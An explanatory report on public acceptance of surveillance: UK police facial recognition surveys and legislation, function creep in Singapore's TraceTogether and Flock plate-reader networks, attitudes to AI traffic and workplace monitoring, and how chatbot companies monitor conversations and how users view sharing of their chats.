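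This result is compatible with the Home Office survey, although it seems to suggest that trust matters less. In the Home Office survey, support was about 73% among people who trusted the police at least somewhat and about 42% among the rest, a difference of 31 points. If 8% of the public moved from trust to distrust and adopted the views of the group they joined, overall support would fall by 8% of 31 points, or about 2.5 points, which surveys of a thousand people can't reliably detect. The calculation is approximate because the Home Office asked about trust in the police generally, while Ritchie and Gray asked about trust in the police's use of this technology.

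People can also want the police to have a tool but doubt that the police will use it well. In the 2026 survey, 89% agreed with the use of facial recognition in criminal investigations, far more than trusted the police to use it responsibly. In the Home Office survey, 68% were concerned that someone might misuse or hack the technology, but only 19% were concerned that it was unreliable or inaccurate. Better software would do little to reassure people whose main worry is who controls it.

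### Who objects and who would stay away

White people and people aged 55 and over were more likely than others to support police use of facial recognition. Black people, people aged 16 to 34, men, graduates and people who identified as lesbian, gay, bisexual or another minority sexuality were more likely to oppose it. Asian respondents were more likely to say that police should never use retrospective recognition, or never use live recognition to find suspects. The Home Office warns that such differences may have causes other than age or ethnicity.

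Familiarity could be one cause. Black people, men, graduates and sexual minorities were also more likely to have heard a lot or a fair amount about police use of facial recognition. But people over 55 were too, and they were the most supportive age group, so learning about the technology doesn't simply turn people against it. Distrust of the police is another possible cause, although in London it follows party politics more closely than ethnicity. The Police Foundation's *London and technology poll June 2026* (2026) found that Green voters were the only group who distrusted the Metropolitan Police on balance.

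Only 20% of respondents to the Home Office survey were concerned that the technology could be biased, but they answered before the Home Office released test results for the software that police used to search the Police National Database. It released the results in December 2025, hours after publishing the survey, according to The Record's *British officials seek to expand facial recognition tech use*. Liberty says that at certain settings the false-positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women. The Home Office says that trained staff check every result, and it plans to replace the software.

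The closest equivalent to uptake for a street camera is whether people avoid the area. In the Home Office survey, 4% said they would completely avoid a public area where police were using live facial recognition, and another 17% would consider avoiding it or spend less time there. Two-thirds said it would make no difference, and 8% would be more willing to go. People from ethnic minorities were more likely to say they would avoid the area or consider avoiding it, and young people were more likely to say they would consider it.

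These are predictions, and people may not act on them. They also depend on the kind of place respondents have in mind, because it is easier to skip a concert than to give up the local shops. Liberty cites a 2019 study by the London Policing Ethics Panel in which 38% of 16- to 24-year-olds said they would stay away from events where they knew police were using live facial recognition.

People can avoid a camera only if they know about it in time. Police put up signs and announce operations online, but Liberty found that one announcement that police in Croydon posted on the day of an operation had only 350 views two days later. Even a prominent sign gives people little choice if the camera covers the only way into a hospital.

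### Polls with other sponsors

Surveys by different sponsors have produced very different results, sometimes within weeks. In September 2019, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Public attitudes to facial recognition technology* (2019) found majority support for facial recognition when it had a clear public benefit and appropriate safeguards. The institute later put the subject to a citizens' jury, the Citizens' Biometrics Council. In October 2019, a poll for the RSA, a British charity concerned with social issues, found that almost two in three people disagreed with police using AI such as facial recognition to identify suspects, according to The Star's *Britons say they oppose police use of facial recognition tech* (2019). The mention of safeguards in one survey and of AI in the other is a more plausible explanation for the difference than a reversal of public opinion in a few weeks.

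King's College London worked with Liberty, which campaigns against police use of the technology, on a survey of more than 2,000 UK adults in June 2025. POST describes the survey's results as similar to the Home Office's, which makes it less likely that the ministry's figures merely reflect its own interests. King's also reports in *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK* that many people did not know how little regulation there was. Some supporters may therefore have assumed that the law contained protections that did not exist.

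In further polling that Liberty commissioned in 2026, more than four in ten people wanted police to use facial recognition only once there were laws to regulate it (*Britons say Government getting it wrong on privacy*, 2026). Liberty presents this as what the public wants, but it is the view of a large minority.

Face Int, a company that sells biometric security, commissioned the polling company Opinium to survey 2,000 British adults about live facial recognition. *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* (McDonald, 2026), published by GB News, reported that 61% feared an error could wrongly implicate them and 57% saw the technology as a step towards a surveillance state. In June, *UK poll finds strong support for facial recognition* (Tarre, 2026) reported more favourable Face Int findings, also based on 2,000 adults. In these, 73% favoured use by police and security forces, and 81%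 favoured use at the border.

Someone can favour a use and still fear its consequences, so these figures are compatible. Even in the May poll, 54% agreed that people who had not committed a crime should not worry about police use of live recognition, while 57% saw a step towards a surveillance state, so at least 11% must have agreed with both statements. In its February poll, Ipsos instead asked people to choose between privacy and catching criminals. It found that 53% were willing to lose some privacy in public if it helped police catch more criminals, while 24% put privacy first. The question favoured the police, because it asked people to suppose that the cameras worked.

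In a 2025 Police Scotland survey, 49% of respondents were comfortable with live facial recognition and 48% were uncomfortable. About 60% were comfortable with it where there was a high risk of sexual offences or violence against women, or at indoor events that terrorists might target. Anyone could take part, and open surveys tend to attract people with strong views. The force said that the survey was not representative, as Biometric Update noted in *Scottish public split over use of live facial recognition by Police Scotland*. The effect of naming a purpose is more credible than the overall split, because the same respondents answered both questions.

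A 2025 survey for the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found much more support for facial recognition. Biometric Update reports in *Scottish public support the use of biometrics in policing, commissioner survey says* that 77% of women and 67% of men supported it, up from 69% and 61% in 2021. The gap between women and men resembles the one in England and Wales, where men were more likely than women to oppose it.

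Comparisons between countries are older and less specific to policing. In 2019, Genia Kostka and colleagues surveyed 6,633 internet users in China, Germany, the UK and the US about facial recognition in general. Acceptance was highest in China and lowest in Germany, with the UK and the US in between. Chinese respondents may have been cautious about criticising something their government promotes, and all four samples excluded people who were not online. These differences are a reason not to treat British levels of acceptance as typical, but the study can't show whether crime, place and trust have the same effects in other countries.

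### The new legal framework

The UK still has no law specifically for police facial recognition. Police rely on their common-law powers, general statutes on data protection, human rights and equality, and official guidance. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached privacy, data protection and equality law by using live facial recognition. Police forces then revised their policies and expanded their use of the technology. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it.

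The government opened a consultation on a new law in December 2025. In January 2026, before it closed, ministers announced 40 vans to add to the existing ten. Liberty complained that, in the consultation, the government assumed that use would grow and never asked whether police should use the technology at all.

The government announced its decision on 4 November 2026. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), a new law will require police use to be proportionate and based on intelligence, so that officers use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. Police will have to use software that has passed independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog will be able to seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules, and police and businesses will have separate legal codes.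 The framework will also cover other public bodies, according to the Home Office's formal response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

The requirement for intelligence fits the survey evidence that acceptance depended heavily on local crime. It could also force police to change their practice. Liberty found that the Metropolitan Police's watchlists barely varied in size across London, which suggests that officers were not choosing names for each location.

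Liberty had asked for stricter limits, modelled on the European Union's AI Act. That law lets police use live recognition in public places only to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The Home Office's November announcement included neither a list of serious crimes nor independent approval of each operation. Most respondents accepted live recognition even for antisocial behaviour, so the government is closer to majority opinion than Liberty is, at least on whether to limit its use to serious crimes.

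The plans are not yet law. On 17 November, William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras in England and Wales, welcomed them in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but said they lacked detail. He asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. The government had not yet put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament. On 25 November, the Home Affairs Committee announced in *New inquiry* (2026) that it would examine police technology, including live facial recognition.

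Police Scotland, by contrast, does not yet use live facial recognition, and the Scottish government intends to make sure it is lawful before any deployment, Computer Weekly reported in *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026).

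## How acceptance is lost when a system is used for more than was promised

Function creep is the use of a monitoring system for purposes beyond the one it was introduced for. People who accepted the first purpose may not accept the later ones. In the British surveys, acceptance of police facial recognition depended on the crime, the place and trust in the police. An operator can start using the system for other crimes or in other places after the public has formed its view.

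Acceptance is usually lost in stages. A police force introduces cameras for a narrow purpose, such as finding stolen cars. The cameras build up a store of data, nearly all of it about people who have not stolen anything. Collecting the data is expensive, but searching it again costs almost nothing, so a new agency asks for access or an existing user looks for something new. The public finds out later, from a reporter or a minister's answer in parliament, and trusts the operator less.

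The later stages depend on stored data. Police can search the past records of a licence-plate reader, but not faces that a live facial recognition system has deleted. Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), argues that mass surveillance "always expands" beyond its first justification. "Always" is too strong, because a decentralised contact-tracing app, for example, leaves no central record of who met whom for the police to request. Singapore did not use this design for its app.

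### TraceTogether in Singapore

Singapore released its contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, in March 2020. Phones running it kept a record of each encounter for 25 days. The health authorities could identify the people in those records, but the government said they would do so only to trace infections. In June 2020, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible, said the data was "purely for contact tracing".

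On 4 January 2021, Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, told Parliament that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. This required no change to the app or the law, because Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code let police order people to hand over data, and the assurance could not override the code. Police had already used this power in a murder investigation. Balakrishnan said the next day that he had not been thinking of the code when he gave the assurance.

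In February, Parliament limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping, and set criminal penalties for misuse. This was stricter than the position in January, but it still allowed more than people had been promised in June.

The disclosure had no visible effect on uptake. Uptake had risen from about 40% of residents after six months to close to 80% by January 2021, including people who carried a Bluetooth token instead of using the app, and it later passed 90%. But the government had announced in late 2020 that people would need the app or token to enter many public places, and it made this compulsory in May 2021. People who felt deceived could not stop using TraceTogether without giving up restaurants and shopping centres.

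Uptake is therefore poor evidence about trust in this case. To measure how much trust was lost, researchers would need answers to the same question from before and after the disclosure. Many Singaporeans may have been content with police using the data in a murder case but still believed the next official assurance a little less.

### How Flock's network works

Flock Safety, based in Atlanta, is the leading seller of licence-plate readers in the US. It has more than 100,000 cameras in the country, according to *What We Know* (Seets, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis that draws on a map maintained by volunteers. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the company has contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies.

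Each camera photographs passing vehicles and records the plate, make, model and colour, along with the time and place. The software can compare each plate with a "hotlist" of wanted vehicles as the car goes by, and police can search the stored records afterwards. Reason's *The belated backlash against Flock cameras* (2026) describes searches of plate-reader data that map a car's past journeys, predict its route or show which other cars have been near it. Officers can run these searches without a judge's approval.

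Sharing turns these local systems into something close to a national one. A detective in Texas who is looking for a car might enter its plate and a reason for the search. The software then checks the records of every agency that shares with the detective's department, and each agency's log shows who searched and the reason given. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that agencies commonly search thousands of networks even without reason to think the car has left the region. It obtained records of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025.

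### New users, new purposes and abuse

The logs showed that the cameras were being used in ways many towns had not expected when they bought them. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* used records from Danville, Illinois, to identify more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had made for federal agencies or with a possible immigration purpose. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had no contract with Flock, so it asked local officers to run searches on its behalf.

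Customs and Border Protection, another federal agency, could directly search more than 80,000 cameras, and one police department said it had not known or understood that it was sharing data with the agency, according to PogoWasRight's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*, which reposts later reporting by 404 Media. Flock said it had paused its federal pilot schemes. But federal agencies can also benefit without running searches. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) describes a hotlist, used across the country, that flags vehicles on behalf of ICE.

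In the best-known single search, in May 2025, an officer in Johnson County, Texas, searched cameras across the US for a woman and gave the reason "had an abortion, search for female". The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but records that emerged later showed that his office had opened a death investigation over the fetus. The search included cameras in states where abortion was legal, so a town's cameras could help another state's police investigate something that was not a crime in that town.

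Other new uses were more mundane. EFF found that police in Little Elm, Texas, ran ten searches across 6,306 networks and listed the reason as "EMPLOYMENT", apparently to check job applicants. But the logged reasons are imperfect evidence of why police ran a search. When EFF asked about a similar entry in Davidson, North Carolina, the police chief called it a "poor choice of words" and said the department did not use plate readers in hiring.

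Some officers abused the system. The Institute for Justice had counted more than 140 examples of plate reader misuse by August 2026, including stalking and wrongful stops, according to its *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026). After a *USA Today* investigation, authorities arrested at least three officers and another lost their job, according to TechRadar's *Trump backs Flock license plate cameras*. The known cases are few compared with millions of searches, but the true number is probably higher, because an officer following a former partner can type in a plausible reason for the search.

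An officer who stalks someone is breaking the rules, so stricter discipline could reduce stalking. But a search on behalf of ICE may be lawful and have the police chief's approval, and discipline would not prevent uses that the rules allow.

### What cities and states did

According to the ACLU, the city council in Flagstaff, Arizona, voted unanimously in December 2025 to cancel its contract with Flock, and Chandler, Arizona, announced in August 2026 that it would stop using the company's cameras. Michigan Public reports that local campaigners often cited mass surveillance and the risk that the data would help federal deportations. Some cities heard the same arguments and kept their cameras for public safety.

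The Institute for Justice (2026), which wants police to need a warrant to search plate-reader data, tracks local governments that have cancelled or not renewed a contract with any plate-reader company since the start of 2025. There were 137 by 28 August 2026, according to *New Database Tracking Cancelations of License Plate Reader Contracts* (2026). That is few compared with Flock's 5,000 contracts, though the two counts do not cover quite the same bodies. A cancellation does not always mean fewer cameras. According to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026), Denver dropped Flock in February 2026 and hired a rival, Axon, under new rules on storing data and sharing it with federal authorities.

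State legislatures moved more slowly. Lawmakers in at least 16 states introduced bills to regulate plate readers in 2026, but only three states had passed them when Winona Radio reported the count. Washington passed one, and Spokane County then switched off nearly 100 cameras. Kentucky also restricted the use and sharing of plate-reader data. The Kentucky State FOP, a police union, says it supports audits, limits on storage and penalties for misuse.

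Two Republican state governments then acted without waiting for new laws. On 28 August 2026, the governor of Texas banned state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras, as EFF's *Texas and Florida Step Back from ALPRs* (2026) reports. Florida ordered the removal of plate readers from land beside state highways, and the cameras became an issue in the midterm elections, according to PBS's *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target*. Some members of Congress proposed tighter rules, and others proposed a ban.

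After the elections, *When Voters Get a Say, Surveillance Tech Loses* (2026), on the campaign site DeFlock The USA, publicised an EFF report that voters were also resisting plate readers at the ballot box. DeFlock The USA and the EFF both oppose the cameras and have an interest in highlighting votes that went their way.

### Why the polls disagree

In 2026 polls, support for licence-plate readers ranged from about 30% to 78%. The largest poll was a YouGov survey of 20,000 people. YouGov shared it with the *Washington Post* in August, and posts such as Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers* brought it to a wider audience. Other polls came from the National Policing Institute (NPI), a policing research organisation, in *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers*; Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, in *What the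 Flock?* (2026); and the commercial pollster CivicScience.

Two companies that sell cameras, Hanwha Vision and LiveView Technologies (LVT), paid for the most favourable results. Winona Radio reported Hanwha Vision's poll. LVT hired The Harris Poll, whose results appear in Security Sales & Integration's *Three-Quarters of Americans Want ‘On/Off’ Switch for AI Surveillance* (2026). LVT's marketing writer promotes the same results in *Survey Shows Strong Support for Security Cameras and ALPR in Public Spaces* (Boucher, 2026).

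| Poll in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LVT/Harris, March | 2,089 adults | Parking where there are plate readers | 78% feel safer |
| Hanwha Vision, May | 1,000 adults | Plate readers | 78% support, including 35% only with strict rules |
| YouGov, August | 20,000 people | Flock's cameras in their community | 38% support, 46% oppose |
| NPI, published by September | 1,435 adults | Police plate readers in their community | 35% support, 54% oppose |
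| Navigator Research, September | 1,000 registered voters | Police use of Flock cameras | About 30% support, 53% oppose |
| CivicScience, undated | US adults | Plate readers, such as Flock's | 43% support, 36% oppose |

Sampling error in polls of 1,000 or more people is far too small to explain these differences. The way pollsters recruit people could explain some of them, since the NPI sample consisted of people who had chosen to take online surveys, as Police1's *Survey* (2026) notes.

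The questions differed far more than the samples. LVT asked people to compare a car park with plate readers to one without. A driver who worries about theft may well prefer the first and still object to police in another state searching a record of the visit. LVT's own report found that people accept targeted monitoring but not the indiscriminate kind, according to KSL's *Americans support targeted AI surveillance, oppose 'indiscriminate' monitoring*.

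The answers a survey offers also affect how much support it finds. Hanwha Vision's 78% support for plate readers includes people who would accept them only with strict rules. Without those people, support falls to 43%. The NPI survey shows the same effect among a single set of respondents. Although 54.4% opposed police use of plate readers in their community, only about a third would end existing programmes, while 44.8% would keep them with new restrictions and 15.6% would keep them as they are. At least 15% of respondents must therefore have opposed the cameras but still wanted to keep existing ones in some form. A headline could accurately report either 35% or 60% support, and Police1, a news site for police officers, led with the 60%.

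Navigator's wording, by contrast, favored opponents of the cameras. When its question set privacy against safety, 55% sided with privacy, agreeing that fighting crime does not justify "putting everyone under constant surveillance" or gathering data about huge numbers of innocent people. Few people are likely to defend constant surveillance of everyone, yet this share was barely higher than the 53% who opposed the cameras in the plainer question. News reports can add their own slant. TechRadar wrote that most Americans opposed the cameras, although the figure in its headline was 47%.

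Sponsors seem to influence results mainly through what they ask. NPI tested persuasion by giving some respondents an accurate but one-sided description of plate readers. The descriptions moved policy preferences by 4.4 points in one direction and 3.0 in the other, far too little to explain the gap between NPI's 35% support and LVT's 78%. Mentioning Flock by name doesn't explain the gap either, because CivicScience did so and found more support than opposition, while NPI asked about plate readers in general and found a majority against.

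Timing may explain part of the difference between sponsors. Both companies' polls were finished by May 2026, before the summer's reports of officers misusing the system, while the YouGov and Navigator polls took place during or after those reports.

### Whether the disclosures caused the opposition

A fall in support after the disclosures would be stronger evidence than high opposition today, and there is some sign of one. TechCrunch, as quoted on Slashdot, called YouGov's August result a reversal from 2025, when a majority was in favour. That implies support fell by at least 12 points, to 38%, if YouGov asked similar people the same question both times.

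Older research suggests the same but is hard to compare. Merola, Lum and colleagues (2014), in *Community Support for License Plate Recognition*, surveyed a random sample of 457 residents and found substantial support for many police uses of plate readers, but little public knowledge of the technology. Some supporters may have imagined a simpler device that only checked for stolen cars.

Opinion about one of the new purposes was already split by September 2025, when YouGov (2025) asked 8,832 US adults about ICE using plate-reader data to track undocumented immigrants. If the answers ran in YouGov's usual order, from strong support to strong opposition, 42% were in favour and 42% against. On the same assumption, a second question found 40% in favour of local governments sharing the data for immigration enforcement and 45% against (YouGov, 2025). Many people presumably welcomed this case of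 function creep, and learning about it may have made some of them like the cameras more.

The NPI results help show how acceptance could fall when a system's purpose changes. Plate readers were acceptable to 88.3% of respondents for finding missing or abducted children but to 17.7% for monitoring protests, so at least 70.6% accepted the first use but not the second. If a town approves cameras to find children and later learns that police have searched them for protesters, most residents would have reason to withdraw their approval even if their values had not changed. EFF did find protest-related searches in the logs.

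Navigator's survey suggests that part of the opposition may instead come from people learning what they had agreed to, with the scandals mainly drawing attention to it. Asked to choose their top three worries from eight, 33% of respondents picked the collection of information on people not suspected of a crime, 33% picked collection without consent, and 32% picked the government's ability to track where people go every day. About 24% picked stalking. The three leading worries describe what the cameras do when everyone follows the rules. By the time of the survey, 61% had heard about the cameras.

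Other things also changed between 2025 and 2026. Most importantly, the federal immigration crackdown could have lowered trust in any system that federal agents might use. The evidence suggests that acceptance probably fell, partly because of function creep, but the polls can't separate its effect from those of publicity and national politics. A much better test would be a survey that repeated the same question in towns where cameras had been used for a new purpose and in similar towns where they had not.

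In the NPI survey, 11.6% said that worry about plate readers had influenced their choice of route or their decision to make a trip at some point during the previous year. Some people have vandalised the cameras, as OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) describes. Vandalism shows how strongly a few people object, but not how many people do.

### Whether safeguards restore support

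When NPI asked which safeguards would increase people's confidence, 41.8% chose independent external audits as the most important. In answer to another question, 57.5% said their support would rise if their police department adopted the safeguards they had picked, and 2.9% said it would fall. The 57.5% must include some opponents, because supporters and undecided people together made up only 45.6% of the sample. But a rise in support could mean moving from strong to mild opposition. People who have just chosen a set of safeguards are also unlikely to say their choices would make no difference.

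Safeguards work at different stages of function creep. Deleting data early leaves less for anyone to search. A warrant requirement would make officers get a judge's approval for each new search of the stored data, and the Institute for Justice argues that abuses will continue without one. An audit detects a bad search only after an officer has made it, although officers may behave better if they expect to be caught.

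In August 2026, Flock made its misuse-detection software mandatory for all customers and cut the default storage period from 30 days to one week in some places, according to Axios. The shorter period is probably the more important change, because it reduces what even an authorised user can find. In the LVT poll, 67% wanted data on vehicles that were not suspicious deleted within 30 days, including 22% who wanted it deleted immediately, so a one-week limit goes further than most respondents had asked for. The 30-day default already used in some places had not prevented the controversy.

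The ACLU's *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* argues that many of the changes fall short, citing the amount of location data that Flock collects and shares. Navigator still found a majority opposed to the cameras a month after the announcement. That is weak evidence that safeguards fail, since many respondents had probably not heard of the changes and others had no reason yet to believe they would work.

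Safeguards that expose misuse can reduce trust at first. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told CBS News that his company had not created police abuse and was the first to "shine a light on it". He has a point about the search logs, since reporters and campaigners got much of their evidence from them. A system that kept no record of searches might have caused fewer scandals while allowing more abuse.

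For some opponents, no safeguard would be enough. EFF (2026) argues that no policy or software update can make plate readers safe, because their purpose is to track everyone regardless of suspicion, though it also wants strict legal limits for as long as they exist. In the NPI survey, about a third of respondents would likewise end existing programmes. A larger group would keep the cameras under new restrictions, and would have to judge those restrictions by how police used the data afterwards.

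## When software does the watching on roads, at work and in chatbots

Licence-plate readers and live facial recognition depend on software, because no police force could employ enough people to read every plate or compare every face with a watchlist. Opinion polls about them therefore can't show whether people object to being watched at all or only to being watched by AI. Using human operators instead might reassure people who object to AI, but not those who object to being watched. Researchers have to compare attitudes to a human and to software doing the same monitoring to tell the two objections apart, and few have done so.

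### Traffic cameras in China, Europe and the US

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Eyes on the Road*, asked people in China, Europe and the US about three ways of running traffic cameras. Each respondent saw a picture and a short description of all three, in varying order:

- In the conventional system, human operators watch the video and alert colleagues if they see an accident.
- In the AI-enhanced system, software detects accidents and traffic violations and identifies information about the vehicles and pedestrians involved, and officers act on what it finds.
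- In the public-shaming system, the software also recognises offenders' faces and displays their photographs, names and ID numbers on roadside screens. China has used such screens against jaywalkers.

Respondents rated each system on 7-point scales, on which 4 is neutral. The acceptance score averaged four items: whether they liked the system, whether there should be more like it, whether it should be illegal and whether they didn't want it in their city. The researchers reversed the last two so a higher score always meant more acceptance. They received 720 responses and kept 601, mostly dropping people who finished in under two and a half minutes. The table gives the average acceptance scores, adjusted for age and gender.

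| System | China (197 people) | Europe (201) | US (203) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| AI-enhanced | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| AI with public shaming | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |

Conventional cameras were about equally acceptable in China, Europe and the US. Adding AI made no significant difference in China, but it lowered acceptance by 0.93 points in Europe and 1.12 in the US, from mild approval on average to neutral or slightly below. Public shaming was the least acceptable system in all three regions, although Chinese respondents still mildly approved of it.

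Privacy was probably only part of the reason. Europeans and Americans thought the AI system was riskier and less transparent than the conventional one, and also less capable of making roads safer. Chinese respondents saw no significant difference in capability. People who doubt that a system works have little reason to accept its risks, as COVIDSafe's critics in Australia had argued.

People in Europe and the US were less willing to accept the software than the human operators, but the descriptions differed in more than who was watching. The human operators looked for accidents, while the software also looked for people breaking the rules and picked out identifying details. Someone who dislikes being fined for jaywalking might have rated human operators just as low if they had issued the fines. The study therefore doesn't show how much AI, enforcement and identification each contributed to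 the lower acceptance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with the public-shaming system, which combined facial recognition, disclosure of personal details and public display.

The regional differences are less reliable than the differences between systems. The researchers recruited people through online platforms and asked participants to pass the survey on, so the samples don't represent the three populations. This affects comparisons between systems less, because each person rated all three. Wang and colleagues suggest that Chinese respondents may be more used to AI in daily life, but they did not test this. Caution about criticising the government may also have raised the Chinese scores, as in Kostka's survey.

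### Human and algorithmic supervisors at work

Experiments on workplace monitoring come closer to isolating the effect of AI. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments with 1,195 participants in total. Depending on the experiment, people recalled being monitored, came up with ideas while a person or an algorithm monitored them, or imagined working in a call centre.

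In most of the experiments, participants felt that they had less autonomy under an algorithm than under a human and criticised the monitoring more. In the two that involved generating ideas, they also performed worse. This is fairly good evidence that people mind monitoring by software more than monitoring by a person, at least when it is used to judge their work. In the call-centre scenario, people felt they lost less autonomy and were less inclined to resist when the algorithm was meant to help them improve rather than to evaluate them.

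Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023) is a broader but older survey of American opinion. It polled 11,004 US adults in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. 61% opposed employers using AI to track workers' movements while they worked, and 51% opposed using it to record exactly what people did on their work computers. About 81% thought workers would feel inappropriately watched. Pew didn't ask about the same monitoring by a human supervisor, so the results can't show how much of the opposition was to AI rather than to monitoring itself. Many more people now use AI at work, so opinion may have changed.

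Employers can now also read what staff type into a company's chatbot account. If a worker asks the chatbot how to deal with a difficult manager, that manager may be able to read the question. Unlike a camera above a desk, the chatbot is a tool the worker chose to use, and much of what it collects is more personal than anything the camera could record.

### How chatbot companies monitor conversations

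AI companies monitor chatbot use partly to stop people from using their systems to plan violence. Like data centre inspections, this human oversight of AI also monitors people. The most detailed public description is OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

Software first checks content and behaviour for possible violations. Classifiers sort text into categories such as threatening or harmless, while reasoning models can take more of the context into account. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files, and blocklists contain banned items. Because a single message may look innocent, OpenAI has also worked on recognising warning signs that build up over a long conversation or across several conversations.

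Trained staff then review what the software has flagged. Suppose a user asks how police respond to a school shooting and what time a particular school closes. The user may be planning an attack, writing a thriller or worrying about a child. A reviewer can read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns in the user's earlier behaviour before dismissing the case, referring it for a fuller investigation or banning the user. OpenAI says that when it bans a user, it also bans their other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. Banned users can appeal.

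OpenAI notifies the police when conversations point to an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A conversation can meet this threshold even if the user has not named a target, a weapon and a time. Staff consult mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. The chatbot directs users at risk of harming themselves to crisis services instead, and OpenAI may notify the parents if the user is a teenager.

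In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would also be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seemed fixated on violence. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that the company may temporarily suspend the account if this happens repeatedly.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to charges, how many concerned specific people, or how many users it had monitored. The number could therefore be high or low relative to the amount of violence people were planning.

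OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page records 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, along with 28 emergency requests and 620 for other information such as account details. If those figures are typical, OpenAI now contacts the police about possible violence more often than governments ask it for content, although one request can cover several accounts. Requiring a warrant for government requests would not limit the reports a company chooses to make.

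In the same six months, OpenAI also sent 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the US clearing house for such cases. Software can recognise a known image by its digital fingerprint, but it has no equivalent way to detect an intention to attack someone. This is one reason referrals about violence need much more human judgement.

### What chatbot users find appropriate

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested which conditions make people more willing to have their chatbot conversations shared. They recruited 300 US adults who used ChatGPT at least monthly and gave each 30 short scenarios based on Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. In each scenario, someone had shared the respondent's own ChatGPT conversations.

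The researchers randomly varied seven features of the scenarios. The recipient could be a hospital, a large technology company, an insurer, a government agency, a charity or one of two kinds of university researcher, based in the US, the European Union or China. The purposes ranged from personalised advertising to fighting terrorism. The researchers also varied which conversations the recipient got, whether the user had been asked for consent, and whether the data was anonymous or had personal details removed. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them, which produced 9,000 ratings of each kind.

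The average rating for appropriateness was 37.6, well below the neutral point of 50, and the average for concern was 67.3. Neither the recipient nor its location had a detectable effect. Nor did the purpose or the subject of the conversations. Only the conditions of the transfer mattered:

| Change in the scenario | Effect on appropriateness | Effect on concern |
|---|---|---|
| User not told about the collection, instead of asked for consent | −4.2 | +2.4 |
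| Personal details left in, instead of removed | −2.0 | +2.3 |
| Conversations not made anonymous | −1.4 | +1.1 (not significant) |

These effects are small. With a hospital as the recipient and all three safeguards in place, the predicted appropriateness rating was only about 41, and removing the safeguards lowered it to about 34. Safeguards therefore made sharing slightly less objectionable, but the average respondent still didn't find it acceptable. The consent condition was weaker than it sounds, because the scenario said only that someone had asked for the user's consent, not that the user had given it.

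The result for recipients differs sharply from that of Feng and colleagues' study of COVID-19 apps, in which the recipient mattered most. People may regard any sharing of their chats as wrong, whoever receives them. Or respondents may have stopped noticing some of the details as they worked through 30 similar paragraphs, though inattention can't be the whole explanation, since they did respond to the safeguards.

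Most Americans in YouGov's survey accepted government monitoring of suspected terrorists online, yet Tran and colleagues found that respondents considered sharing no more appropriate for fighting terrorism than for improving the user's experience. YouGov asked about monitoring suspects, whom most respondents would picture as other people, while Tran and colleagues' scenarios involved the respondent's own conversations and gave no grounds for suspicion. Chatbot monitoring resembles these scenarios because software has to check ordinary users' messages to find the few that are dangerous. However, the experiment did not include a report to the police about a user who seemed about to hurt someone, and respondents might have judged that quite differently.

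People use chatbots for sensitive matters despite these concerns. In the same study, 82% of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average respondents doubted that their chats would stay private. Still, 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and about 27% their mental health. The sample had a higher share of men, Democrats and graduates than the US population, so these percentages may not hold for users in general.

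In a June 2026 survey by DuckDuckGo, 32% of AI users similarly said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from people they trusted, such as a close friend, a parent or a doctor. DuckDuckGo surveyed 1,944 US adults from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender and region, and did not weight the answers. The company sells itself on privacy and promotes its own chatbot service alongside the results, so it benefits if people worry about its competitors.

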